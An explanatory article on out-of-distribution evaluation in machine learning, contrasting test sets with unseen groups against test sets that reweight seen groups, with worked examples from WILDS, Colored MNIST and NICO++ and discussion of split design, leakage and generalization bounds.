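# Out-of-distribution test sets with unseen groups or with new group proportions, and how the choice changes robustness results

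## The two kinds of test set

An out-of-distribution test set contains examples that differ systematically from a machine-learning model's training data. Researchers use these sets to estimate how well a model will perform after deployment, when the patients, cameras or writers may no longer resemble those in the training data. Some test sets include examples from a group that was absent from training, such as patients at a new hospital. Others contain only groups that appeared in training, but in different proportions. Scores on the two kinds of test set are easy to confuse, and a method that raises one may not change the other.

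Two datasets from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a widely used benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, illustrate the difference. In Camelyon17, a classifier must decide whether the centre of a small patch from a microscope slide of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The slides come from five hospitals in the Netherlands. Koh and colleagues trained on three of them and tested on another. Their standard classifier was right on 93.2 percent of held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3 percent of patches from the new one. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a rerun of this baseline, with 96.6 percent accuracy at the training hospitals and 78.7 and 67.3 percent at the two hospitals outside training.

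In CivilComments, a classifier must sort online comments into toxic and non-toxic. The test set contains no new groups, since comments that mention Muslims, Black people or any of six other identities also occur in the training data, but some groups are rare. For instance, 520 of the 133,782 test comments are toxic and mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam, and the training data have similar proportions. The standard classifier reached 92.2 percent accuracy overall. Koh and colleagues also scored it separately on toxic and non-toxic comments for each of the eight identities, and its accuracy on the worst of these sixteen groups was 56.0 percent.

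### Basic terms

A *group* is a set of examples that share a source, such as a hospital or camera, or one or more attributes, such as being toxic and mentioning Muslims. A group is *seen* if the training data contain any examples from it and *unseen* otherwise.

Evaluations divide their data by purpose, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains for students. The *training set* is used to fit the model's parameters. The *validation set* is used to make choices that training does not, such as the learning rate or when to stop. The *test set* stands in for the data the model will receive in deployment.

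Both classifiers above were trained with *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the standard training method. ERM adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over the training examples, where loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. Every example counts equally, so a large group influences the result far more than a small one.

*Average accuracy*, the fraction of all test examples that the model gets right, has the same bias towards large groups. The 520 comments just mentioned make up 0.4 percent of their test set, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose only 0.4 points of average accuracy. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, however small that group is.

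### Test sets as mixtures

Let P_g stand for the distribution of examples within group g. For a hospital, that means what its images look like and how often they contain tumour. The training distribution is a mixture of such groups:

P_train = Σ_g a_g P_g

The test distribution mixes the same list of groups with other weights:

P_test = Σ_g b_g P_g

The weights are shares, so none is negative and the weights in each mixture sum to 1. The list includes every group that appears in either mixture, so some shares can be zero.

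In a *reweighted test set*, the test share b_g is positive only for groups whose training share a_g is positive, and the test shares differ from the training shares. In an *unseen-group test set*, b_g is positive for at least one group where a_g is zero. Camelyon17 is a clear example of an unseen-group test set because all its test data come from one hospital that is absent from the training data.

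A test set can also be a *hybrid*, in which some groups are seen and others unseen, or one attribute is new and another has only changed in frequency. FMoW, a set of satellite images in the same benchmark, is a hybrid by design. Its training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 or later, so every test year is unseen. The five world regions occur in both periods, though Africa has far fewer images than the Americas. A baseline model reached 55.3 percent accuracy in the Americas and 32.8 percent in Africa. The later date and the shortage of African training images may each have contributed to the African figure, but the score does not measure their effects separately.

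Both formulas assume that P_g is the same in training and test, but this can fail. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that a change of scanner or technician within a single hospital can affect a model significantly. If a hospital replaces its scanner after the training data are collected, its share is positive in both training and test, but its P_g changes. Treating each combination of hospital and scanner as its own group would be safer. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), the three reference hospitals in Camelyon17 share a scanner type and the other two each use a different one, so a new hospital there also means a new scanner type.

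### A worked example

Suppose a tumour classifier trains on slides from hospital A (90 percent of the data) and hospital B (10 percent), but none from hospital C. Its accuracy on new slides is 95 percent at A, 80 percent at B and 65 percent at C. In the table, the model stays the same and only the mix of hospitals in the test set changes.

| Test set | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
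|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as training | 90% | 10% | 0% | 93.5% | 80% |
| Reweighted, equal shares | 50% | 50% | 0% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Reweighted, mostly B | 10% | 90% | 0% | 81.5% | 80% |
| Unseen group only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| Hybrid | 40% | 40% | 20% | 83% | 65% |

The hybrid average is 0.4 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 65 = 83 percent. This is higher than the average on the reweighted set dominated by B, even though the hybrid set includes a hospital where the model does much worse. A reader therefore can't tell from the average alone which kind of test set produced it.

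The averages in the reweighted rows must lie between 80 and 95 percent whatever the shares, because a weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest terms. Anyone with enough held-out slides from A and B can therefore work out the result of every reweighted test in advance. Finding the 65 percent for C requires slides from C, however much data is available from A and B.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use the same reasoning for training. They consider every possible mixture of the training groups and look for the one with the highest expected loss. Expected loss is linear in the shares, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of possible shares, where a single group has all the weight. If L_g is the expected loss on group g, then

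max over all b of Σ_g b_g L_g = max over g of L_g

Protecting a model against every reweighting of the groups therefore means improving its worst group. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO) does this by minimizing the loss of the worst training group instead of the average loss. Its guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups.

The equivalence also clears up an oddity in CivilComments. Its test set has roughly the same proportions as its training set, so strictly speaking nobody has reweighted it. The reweighting happens in the scoring: reporting the lowest group accuracy amounts to testing on the least favourable mixture. (The fit is not perfect, because one comment can mention several identities or none, whereas the formulas assume that each example belongs to one group.)

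### Cases near the border

A group counts as seen even if it is very rare in the training data. Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 (1.2 percent) show waterbirds on land. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines a missing attribute value as a special case of a scarce one, which is mathematically sound because zero is the limit of a small share. The difference still matters in training, because a method can give more weight to 56 images but can't do this for a group with no images.

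In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) study the case where the training data contains no waterbirds on land. If groups are pairs of bird and background, this pair is an unseen group, even though the training data includes both waterbirds and land backgrounds. Mahajan and colleagues call this "compositional shift" and show that the missing pair can be written in terms of the others, since landbird on land, minus landbird on water, plus waterbird on water, gives waterbird on land. Under a particular assumption about the data (roughly, that each attribute adds its own separate term to the log-probability of an image), they prove that a classifier can extrapolate to any combination reachable by sums of this kind, but to no others. No such sum produces a hospital that is absent from the training data. A description of an unseen-group test should therefore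 state whether the unseen group has a new attribute value or only a new pairing of values seen in training.

A group absent from the training data can still be a mixture of training groups. For example, a new clinic might send all its slides to the laboratories of hospitals A and B, and its images would then be a mixture of theirs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) covers the general case. If the new domains are weighted averages of the training domains, generalizing to them becomes a problem of distributionally robust optimization, the family of methods that includes Group DRO. *Contextures* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of shift by support, meaning the set of inputs that can occur, rather than by group labels. By that definition, the clinic would be a case of reweighting.

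### Conflicting names

Researchers don't use consistent terms for these distinctions, and the most common term, "subpopulation shift", is the least reliable. Koh and colleagues use it only when every test group also occurs in training, and use "domain generalization" when the training and test groups are disjoint. In the same year, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) used "subpopulation shift" in *BREEDS* for nearly the opposite situation, in which the test subpopulations are absent from training. In their example, a model learns the class "dog" from Poodles and Terriers and must then recognize Dalmatians. They mention a change in frequencies alone as a milder variant.

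*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) widened the term "subpopulation shift" to cover both kinds of test set. Its benchmark divides the shift into four basic types, including "attribute generalization", in which the test set contains unseen groups. Three of the benchmark's twelve datasets contain this type, including one taken from BREEDS.

| Authors | Seen groups in new proportions | Groups absent from training |
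|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | subpopulation shift | domain generalization |
| Santurkar and colleagues | milder subpopulation shift | subpopulation shift |
| Yang and colleagues | subpopulation shift: spurious correlations, attribute imbalance, class imbalance | subpopulation shift: attribute generalization |
| Wiles and colleagues | spurious correlation, low-data drift | unseen data shift |
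| Mucsányi and colleagues | cross-bias generalization (nearest match) | cross-domain generalization |

Later papers still differ in their terminology. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *ProME* (2026) both define subpopulation shift as a change in group weights, as Koh and colleagues do, while *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) also applies the term to datasets with unseen attributes. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses "domain shift" for the Camelyon17 case. Mucsányi and colleagues advise readers to look at the exact ingredients of a setting before its name. For a test set, the most important ingredient is a_g, each test group's share of the training data.

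### Different targets

Koh and colleagues typically aim for good performance on the worst group when the test groups were seen in training, and for good average performance over the test distribution when they were not. Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, treats reweighting as a special case of domain generalization and considers this change of target the crucial difference between the two.

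Reporting worst-group accuracy makes sense for reweighted tests because nobody knows the group shares that a deployed model will meet, and worst-group accuracy is a floor for all of them. The case for averaging over unseen groups is weaker, and the practice seems to be partly habit. A low score at one unseen hospital can matter as much as a low score on one seen group, although accuracy at the next hospital could be lower than at any of the test hospitals. Koh and colleagues depart from the average where the application calls for it. For product reviews by unseen reviewers, they report the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, and for wealth estimates in unseen countries, they use the lower of the urban and rural results.

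These conventions make results from the two designs hard to compare. The tumour classifier's 70.3 percent is an average over a whole hospital, while the toxicity classifier's 56.0 percent is the lowest of sixteen group scores. The difference between these figures therefore does not show that a rare group is harder than an absent one. The toxicity classifier's average is 92.2 percent, which gives no sign of the low group score.

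## Building the split and checking which groups overlap

A dataset becomes a reweighted or an unseen-group test only when someone divides it, because the division fixes each test group's share of the training data. The work goes best in this order:

1. State what will be new at deployment, such as new hospitals, or only new patients at the same hospitals.
2. Choose the grouping variable that captures this novelty.
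3. Count the training examples that each test group would have under the planned split. A count of zero means that the group is unseen.
4. Assign the examples. For an unseen-group test, each held-out group goes whole into the validation or the test set. For a reweighted test, every group is divided between training and test, in shares that the designer chooses.
5. Check for leakage, meaning test examples that are near-copies of training examples or share a source with them that the deployed model's inputs would not share.

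The first step follows a principle that Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) give in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*: the validation set should relate to the training set in the same way that the clinic's future data will. An app that will monitor patients from its training set needs a test on later recordings from those patients, while an app for the general public needs a test on people outside the training set, even if both apps train on the same recordings.

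The variable that defines the split can be coarser than the one used for scoring. In GlobalWheat, the wheat-detection dataset in WILDS, a group is one photo session, defined by its field, date and sensor. Some sessions are closely related. For example, the University of Queensland photographed wheat at Gatton on 9 October 2015 and again five days later. A random split by session could put one of these in the training set and the other in the test set. Koh and colleagues kept each country entirely on one side of the split and averaged accuracy over sessions.

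### The iWildCam split

iWildCam, the wildlife dataset in the same benchmark, is a good model to copy. A classifier must name the species in a photo from a camera trap, a fixed camera that motion sets off. There are 182 classes, one of them "empty". Ecologists keep installing cameras in new places, so the camera is what will be new and therefore the grouping variable.

| Set | Cameras | Images |
|---|---|---|
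| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| Held-out-group validation | 32 others | 14,961 |
| Unseen-group test | 48 others | 42,791 |
| Seen-group validation | training cameras, other days | 7,314 |
| Seen-group test | training cameras, other days | 8,154 |

Koh and colleagues first divided the cameras at random into validation cameras, test cameras and the rest. They then randomly divided the remaining cameras' photos by date into a training set and two seen-group sets. Splitting by date matters because photos from one camera on one day can share the weather, the light and even the individual animal.

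Koh and colleagues then corrected the split in three ways. They moved cameras to training if those cameras had so few dates that none of their photos had been assigned there, since this would have put unseen cameras into the seen-group sets. They kept all photos from one burst together, because a camera trap fires several times at the same animal. They also removed test photos of species that never occur in training, because a classifier can't predict a class it was never given as an option, and the test would have mixed new cameras with new classes.

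Each camera has between 1 and 8,494 images, with a median of 194. A few cameras can therefore dominate an average over images, and the effective sample size for a claim about new cameras is closer to the 48 cameras than to the 42,791 images.

### Known groups in new articles and new years

For CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset, Koh and colleagues randomly assigned each news article, with all its comments, to the training, validation or test set. This put 269,038 comments in training and 45,180 in validation. If articles are the groups, every test comment belongs to an unseen group, although all the identities appear in training. The benchmark scores classifiers by identity to test whether they perform worse on comments about some identities than others. Keeping each article's comments together guards against leakage, since they often discuss the same event and reply to each other.

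Because some groups were small, Koh and colleagues also merged several identities into "LGBTQ" and "other religions", left out mentions of mental illness, and tripled the number of articles in the test set. Each identity then had at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments. At 56 percent accuracy, the standard error for a group of 520 independent comments is about 2.2 percentage points. With 50 comments it would be about 7 points, which is too large to tell most methods apart.

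A classifier could be equally accurate on comments about two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. Separate scores for toxic and non-toxic comments would show this difference.

FMoW, the hybrid satellite-image dataset with unseen years and seen regions, has 76,863 training images from before 2013, 19,915 validation images from 2013 to 2015, and 22,108 test images from after 2015. The overlap check also needs to count shared locations. Training, validation and test images come from different coordinates, so the same stadium photographed in 2010 and 2016 can't appear in both training and test. A deployed system might well see that stadium again, so the test is a little stricter than some real uses.

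Splitting the years at random would be wrong because satellite images arrive in chronological order, and a model trained on images from 2017 would have an advantage that no deployed system has. The benchmark also includes validation and test sets from the years seen in training, with 11,483 and 11,327 images from before 2013.

### One test set under two groupings

The way groups are defined affects the counts and, in some cases, whether the test set is described as having unseen groups or new group proportions. Colored MNIST, a synthetic dataset introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is a clear example. Images of the handwritten digits 0–4 get label 0, and those of 5–9 get label 1. Each label is flipped with probability 0.25, and the image is then coloured green for label 0 and red for label 1, with some exceptions. The rate of exceptions defines an "environment". It is 20 percent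 in the first training environment, 10 percent in the second and 90 percent in the test environment, so colour and label agree in 80, 90 and 10 percent of images, respectively.

If we treat each environment as a group, the test group is unseen. It also can't be a mixture of the two training groups, because any such mixture has an agreement rate between 80 and 90 percent, and the test group's rate is outside that range.

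A group is now a combination of label and colour. If the two labels are equally common and the training environments are equally large, the groups have the shares below.

| Group | Training, 80% agreement | Training, 90% agreement | Training, pooled | Test, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 0, green | 40% | 45% | 42.5% | 5% |
| Label 1, red | 40% | 45% | 42.5% | 5% |
| Label 0, red | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 45% |
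| Label 1, green | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 45% |

Every group appears in the training data, so this is a reweighted test set. The contents of each group also stay the same, as the mixture formulas require. Colour depends only on the label, not on the shape of the digit, so three quarters of the images with label 0 show a digit from 0 to 4, whatever their colour and environment. The shift therefore consists entirely of changes in the proportions of the four groups.

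A classifier that uses only colour is right on every image in the first two rows of the table and wrong on every image in the last two, so it gets 85 percent on the pooled training data and 10 percent on the test. A classifier that uses only shape gets 75 percent in every row, which is why *Fishr* (2021) gives 75 percent as the test accuracy of a model that does not use colour. As with any reweighted test, held-out training images with known colours are enough to calculate both test scores in advance.

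The regrouping works only if every cell has some training images. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies a simplified version in which each image is two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour, and the rate of exceptions can take any value strictly between 0 and 1. If the rate were 0 in both training environments, the last two rows of the table would have no training images, and the test set would contain unseen groups under either grouping.

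A paper that uses Colored MNIST should report both descriptions, because each applies to different methods. A method that receives only the environment labels has to extrapolate, while one that also receives the colours can give more weight to the 7.5 percent cells. A gain on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of a gain on new hospitals or cameras, where the training data usually contain no such cells to reweight.

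### Empty cells

Designers can build a reweighted test from such a table by choosing the number of images in each cell. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this with NICO, a collection of photos of animals and vehicles in different contexts. The two training environments together contain every combination, with 790 animals in forests and 30 on snow, and 30 vehicles in forests and 790 on snow. The test set reverses the pattern, with 10 animals in forests and 90 on snow.

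NICO's successor, *NICO++* by Zhang, He and colleagues, contains about 232,400 photos of 80 categories. Ten contexts, such as grass, water and dim light, apply to all categories, and each category has ten more of its own. The version in Yang and colleagues' benchmark has 62,657 training images and crosses 60 classes with six contexts, which makes 360 cells. The cells average 174 images, but some are empty and the largest has 811.

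Counting examples by context alone, or by class alone, can miss a combination that never appears in training. If the training data show some animals in water but one species only in other contexts, both "water" and the species have positive counts, while their combination has zero. Yang and colleagues define attribute generalization for each label separately, so a context missing from a single class is enough to count as attribute generalization. The count in step three should use the full cross-table, and a report should give scores for empty cells separately from scores for rare ones. An average over both would hide whether a method had learned more from a few examples or generalized to combinations with none.

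### Which groups to hold out, and how many

Choosing test groups at random suits a dataset with many groups. The 48 test cameras in iWildCam can represent cameras that ecologists install later, provided that those cameras are in the same kinds of places as the present ones. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, and Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. The score at that hospital is best read as a stress test, and accuracy at a typical new hospital could be higher.

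Even with several dozen groups drawn at random, results can depend heavily on which groups are drawn. The standard iWildCam classifier had an average accuracy of 62.7 percent on the validation cameras and 71.6 percent on the test cameras. But its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each species, was higher on the validation cameras (37.4) than on the test cameras (31.0). Koh and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the share of empty photos and to which species were present in each set.

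If a test set holds out only one group, the result can depend mostly on which group that is. In GlobalWheat, the same training procedure gave 16.0 percent accuracy on one unseen session in Arizona and 77.1 percent on one in Canada.

Zhang and colleagues make this the main argument for their design. The field usually uses leave-one-out evaluation, which tests on each domain in turn after training a model on all the others. They consider it a compromise forced by small datasets, since popular collections such as PACS (photos, art, cartoons and sketches) have only four domains. Each model is tested on just one domain, although a deployed model must handle many conditions. The spread of scores across domains is also hard to interpret, because each score comes from a model trained on a different set of domains.

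Their standard protocol uses six of the common contexts. In each of three rounds, a model trains on four contexts and is tested on the other two. The test pairs are autumn and rock, dim light and grass, and outdoor and water. In the second round, ERM reached 72.4 percent in dim light and 82.3 percent on grass. The training contexts were the same for both figures, so the ten-point difference comes from the test contexts.

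The protocol only partly solves the problem that Zhang and colleagues raise with leave-one-out. They report a standard deviation of 4.39 points for ERM, but this figure pools results from all six contexts, and so from three different training sets. A cleaner design would fix one training set and test on every remaining context, though the training data would be less varied.

They also offer two harder arrangements in which the contexts differ from category to category. In the "random" one, a context can dominate the training photos of one category and appear in the test photos of another, so a model that associates the context with the first category misclassifies those test photos. In the "compositional" one, the dominant training contexts come from a pool that never appears in the test. ERM scored 74.2 percent in the random arrangement and 78.0 percent in the compositional one.

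A deliberate choice of very unusual groups carries another risk, which is that the correct labels themselves may follow a different rule there. Zhang and colleagues call a difference in inputs "covariate shift" and a difference in the labelling rule "concept shift". For loss functions that are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, they prove that

test loss ≥ concept shift − covariate shift − training loss

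If the labelling rule changes a lot while the inputs barely change, no model that fits the training data can do well, and the test can't separate good methods from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues' larger estimate of concept shift is 0.192 for NICO++ and 0.537 for PACS. These numbers need care because they rely on trained models to estimate the labelling rules. If a model trained on photos misclassifies sketches, the error counts as concept shift even though people would label photos and sketches the same way. Such errors may account for much of the high value for PACS.

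### Leakage between the sides

A split that separates groups correctly at one level can still leak at another. Medical researchers describe this problem as a choice between record-wise and subject-wise splits. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, a tutorial on health-care data, defines a subject-wise split as one that never puts the same person's events in both the training and test sets. A record-wise split divides events without regard to whose they are, so one person's events can end up in both sets.

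Suppose that 20 people, half of them ill, each contribute 100 recordings, and that a model learns to identify the speakers but learns nothing about the illness. After a record-wise split, every test speaker also appears in training, so the model can match each recording to its speaker's diagnosis and scores 100 percent. After a subject-wise split, the test speakers are new and the model scores about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

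In the commentary *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, M. A. Little also takes Saeb and colleagues to argue that complex predictors can exploit a link between identity and diagnosis, and that a record-wise split fails to expose this. Little adds that a subject-wise split leaves an important problem unsolved. It doesn't remove every shortcut. If a clinic recorded all its patients on one phone and all its healthy volunteers on another, a model could infer the diagnosis from the phone, even for people who weren't in its training data.

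The tumour data contain a milder example. The 93.2 percent accuracy at the training hospitals comes from patches on the same 30 slides as the training patches. Koh and colleagues cut patches of 96 by 96 pixels at steps of 32 pixels, so two neighbours share two thirds of their area, and a validation patch can overlap a training patch. The 93.2 percent is therefore probably too high an estimate of accuracy on new slides from those hospitals. Koh and colleagues provide no seen-hospital test set with patches from the training slides, because in practice nobody would have labels for only a random selection of the patches on a slide.

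Most of these errors can be found by counting how many values of each metadata identifier (patient, slide, device, burst, article, coordinates, date) occur on both sides of the split. Each overlap should have a reason. In iWildCam, for example, the seen-group test set shares cameras with training on purpose, but no burst should appear in both. Where identifiers are missing, the best alternative is to search for near-identical images or texts.

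### Measuring a split without group labels

Some datasets have no group labels, or labels too coarse to show what has changed. For these, Ye and colleagues propose two numbers. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, such as colour or background, with density p(z) in training and q(z) in the test. Let S be the set of values that occur on only one side, and T the set of values that occur on both. Then

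diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Diversity shift measures how much of the training and test data has feature values that the other set lacks. Correlation shift measures how much the relationship between a shared feature and the label y differs between the two sets, with less weight on values that are rare in either set. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

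Colored MNIST has a diversity shift of 0, because both colours occur in both training and test. For correlation shift, each colour has a density of one half in training and test, so the square root of the product of the two densities is also one half. For either colour, the label matches it with probability 0.85 in the pooled training data and 0.10 in the test data. The difference is 0.75 for each of the two labels, or 1.5 in total, so the formula gives ½ × (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1.5) = 0.75.

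The two measures only roughly match the distinction between unseen and reweighted groups. In the earlier example with hospitals A, B and C, let z be the hospital. The hybrid test set, with 20 percent of its slides from the unseen hospital C, has a diversity shift of ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. A test set with slides from A alone contains nothing new but has a diversity shift of 0.05, because the formula also counts training values that are missing from the test. Both measures can also be zero when the test set differs greatly from the training data. Moving from 90 percent A to 90 percent B gives zero on both if tumours are equally common at the two hospitals, yet this reweighting lowered the example classifier's average accuracy by 12 points.

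Real features are unknown, so Ye and colleagues estimate them. They train a neural network to tell training examples from test examples, given both the input and the label. They then estimate the density of the network's learned features in the training and test data, and treat a region as one-sided where either density is close to zero. They approximate the integrals by random sampling. They balance the classes throughout, so the procedure doesn't detect a change in label frequencies alone. It also needs labelled test data, so it can audit an existing benchmark but can't predict the shift a deployed model will encounter.

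| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| NICO, in their split | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

The estimates sort most datasets as expected, and Ye and colleagues used them to choose benchmarks of each kind. No method consistently beat ERM on these benchmarks. The estimates are rough, though. The value for Colored MNIST is well below the 0.75 that the formula gives for colour alone. The value for Camelyon17 exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1, and its error bar is almost as large as the whole scale. One run on PACS with a different network produced 2.68.

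Group labels could not have produced the result for ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the standard image-classification dataset ImageNet. People can hardly tell its photos from the originals. Its correlation shift of 0.49 suggests that some features relate differently to the labels, but does not show which ones. Ye and colleagues caution that neither measure indicates how hard a test set is.

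## Why unseen groups are usually harder

When a test set changes only the proportions of the training groups, held-out data from those groups give an upper bound on the model's error. An unseen group has no such bound without an assumption about how it relates to the training groups. In practice, unseen groups are usually harder, though some are easier than a rare group in the training data.

### The ceiling for seen groups

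The error on a reweighted test set, Σ_g b_g L_g, is an average of the group error rates L_g weighted by each group's share b_g of the test set, so it can't exceed the error on the worst group. Suppose a model has error rates of 5, 10 and 30 percent on three groups that make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of the training data. Its error on new data with the same shares is 8.5 percent. If the shares change to 10, 20 and 70 percent, the error rises to 23.5 percent. The maximum is 30 percent, when the test set contains only the third group. This maximum has to be estimated from held-out data, and with 50 examples from the third group, its standard error is about 6.5 percentage points.

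If a fourth group, absent from training, makes up a share c of the test set, the overall error is (1 − c) times the average error on the seen groups plus c times the error on the new group. The training data does not limit the error on the new group, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

| Share of the new group in the test set | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|
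| 0% | 5% | 30% |
| 5% | 4.75% | 33.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 44% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the new group is a small share of the test set, it can raise the average error only a little. The error within that group could still be 100 percent in any of the last three rows.

### Importance weights

An analyst can also estimate the error on a reweighted test set from a sample with the training shares, by counting some examples more heavily than others. Multiplying and dividing each term by the training share a_g gives

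Σ_g b_g L_g = Σ_g a_g (b_g / a_g) L_g

The right-hand side averages the loss over data with the training shares, after multiplying each example's loss by its *importance weight*, b_g / a_g. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the training images. To estimate the error on a test set where they make up a quarter, we would give each of those images a weight of about 21.

Large weights make the estimate depend on a few examples. The table below assumes a held-out sample of 10,000 examples and a test set with three equally common groups. The second group always makes up 20 percent of the sample, and the first and third groups split the remaining 80 percent in varying proportions. The effective sample size, 10,000 / Σ_g (b_g² / a_g), is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision.

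| Share of the third group in the sample | Its examples | Its weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 3.3 | about 5,500 |
| 1% | 100 | 33 | about 850 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 333 | about 90 |
| 0% | 0 | undefined | none |

More data would solve the problem in the first three rows. In the last row, the group is absent, so calculating its weight requires dividing by zero, and there are no losses to multiply by the weight. Leaving the group out of the sum doesn't help, because that amounts to assuming that the model makes no errors on it.

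Some robust training methods have the same limit. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that many of them prepare a model for every distribution within a certain f-divergence (such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence) of the training sample. These distributions can only reweight examples already in the sample. A Wasserstein distance instead measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another, so it allows new inputs that lie close to old ones.

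### Groups drawn from a common distribution

To draw conclusions about an unseen group from training data, one must assume that something stays the same between training and test, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

The most common assumption is that groups are independent draws from a probability distribution, as statistics usually assumes of examples. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) assumes this of both the training groups and the test group, and each group then produces its own examples. The paper's motivating case is flow cytometry, which measures the properties of individual blood cells. A pathologist marks the cells of one type, such as lymphocytes, before making a diagnosis. Each patient is a group, and a laboratory that has marked cells from many patients wants to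 mark the next patient's cells automatically. If the next patient comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, the laboratory can use the earlier patients to estimate the average error over future patients.

Blanchard and colleagues study a predictor that also receives all the new patient's unmarked cells. They prove that if the distribution of a patient's cells determines how the cells should be marked, the ideal predictor of this kind does as well on each new patient as the best possible classifier for that patient. A model tested on one image at a time doesn't get this extra information.

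Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, tested classifiers on blood samples from 30 transplant patients, leaving out one patient at a time. A classifier trained on the pooled cells of the other patients averaged 92.0 percent accuracy (± 8.2). Their best method, which also used each patient's overall distribution of cells, reached 94.8 percent (± 3.8). New patients were therefore not very hard on average, but accuracy varied a good deal between them.

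The assumption is less convincing when the groups are not a random sample. The five hospitals in Camelyon17, for example, are not a random sample of the hospitals that might later use the model.

### Why the number of groups matters

If groups are random draws, the number of groups is also a sample size. Suppose a model's error varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its average error over three random hospitals will typically differ from the average over all hospitals by about 6 points, even with a million slides from each of the three.

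Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a bound that separates the two sample sizes. Let there be N training groups with m examples each, and a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

average loss on new groups ≤ training loss + 2R_mN + 2R_N + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2mN) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

The two R terms measure how flexible the type of model is, roughly by how well it could fit random labels. The first depends on the total number of examples and the second on the number of groups. Adding examples to each group shrinks only the terms that contain m.

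With δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.35 for three training hospitals, which is too large to limit an error rate that cannot exceed 1. For the 243 training cameras in iWildCam it is 0.26, while the corresponding term for all 129,809 photos is only 0.01. The bound assumes equally many examples per group, so the iWildCam figures are approximate. Reducing the last term to 0.05 would take about 6,600 groups. Real errors can be much lower than such bounds allow, but Blanchard and colleagues' bound also has a term proportional to 1/√N, which would remain even with unlimited data from each group.

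Both results concern the average over new groups. For a single new group, Li and colleagues add a margin that depends on how much the error varies between groups. With confidence 1 − κ,

error on one new group ≤ average error + √((1 − κ) / κ) × standard deviation between groups

If the three groups with errors of 5, 10 and 30 percent have the same mean (15 percent) and standard deviation (10.8 points) as the whole population of groups, then the error on a new group is at most 47 percent at 90 percent confidence. The error on any mixture of the seen groups is at most 30 percent.

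The worst seen group is a poor guide to how badly a model could do on new groups. If four groups are drawn at random and the model has trained on none of them, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the fourth has a one in four chance of being worse than the other three. With 99 earlier groups, the chance that a new group is the worst falls to one in a hundred. If the model has trained on the earlier groups, the chance is probably higher, because training usually improves results on them.

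### Limited divergence

Another approach is to assume a limit on how much the new group differs from the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a 2010 result by Ben-David and colleagues that bounds the error on the test group by the training error plus a measure of divergence between the training and test data.

The simplest such measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A model's error rate is the probability of one such event, so it cannot differ between the two distributions by more than this distance. If a model has an error rate of 8.5 percent on the training mixture and the new group is at a distance of 0.1 from that mixture, its error rate on the new group is at most 18.5 percent.

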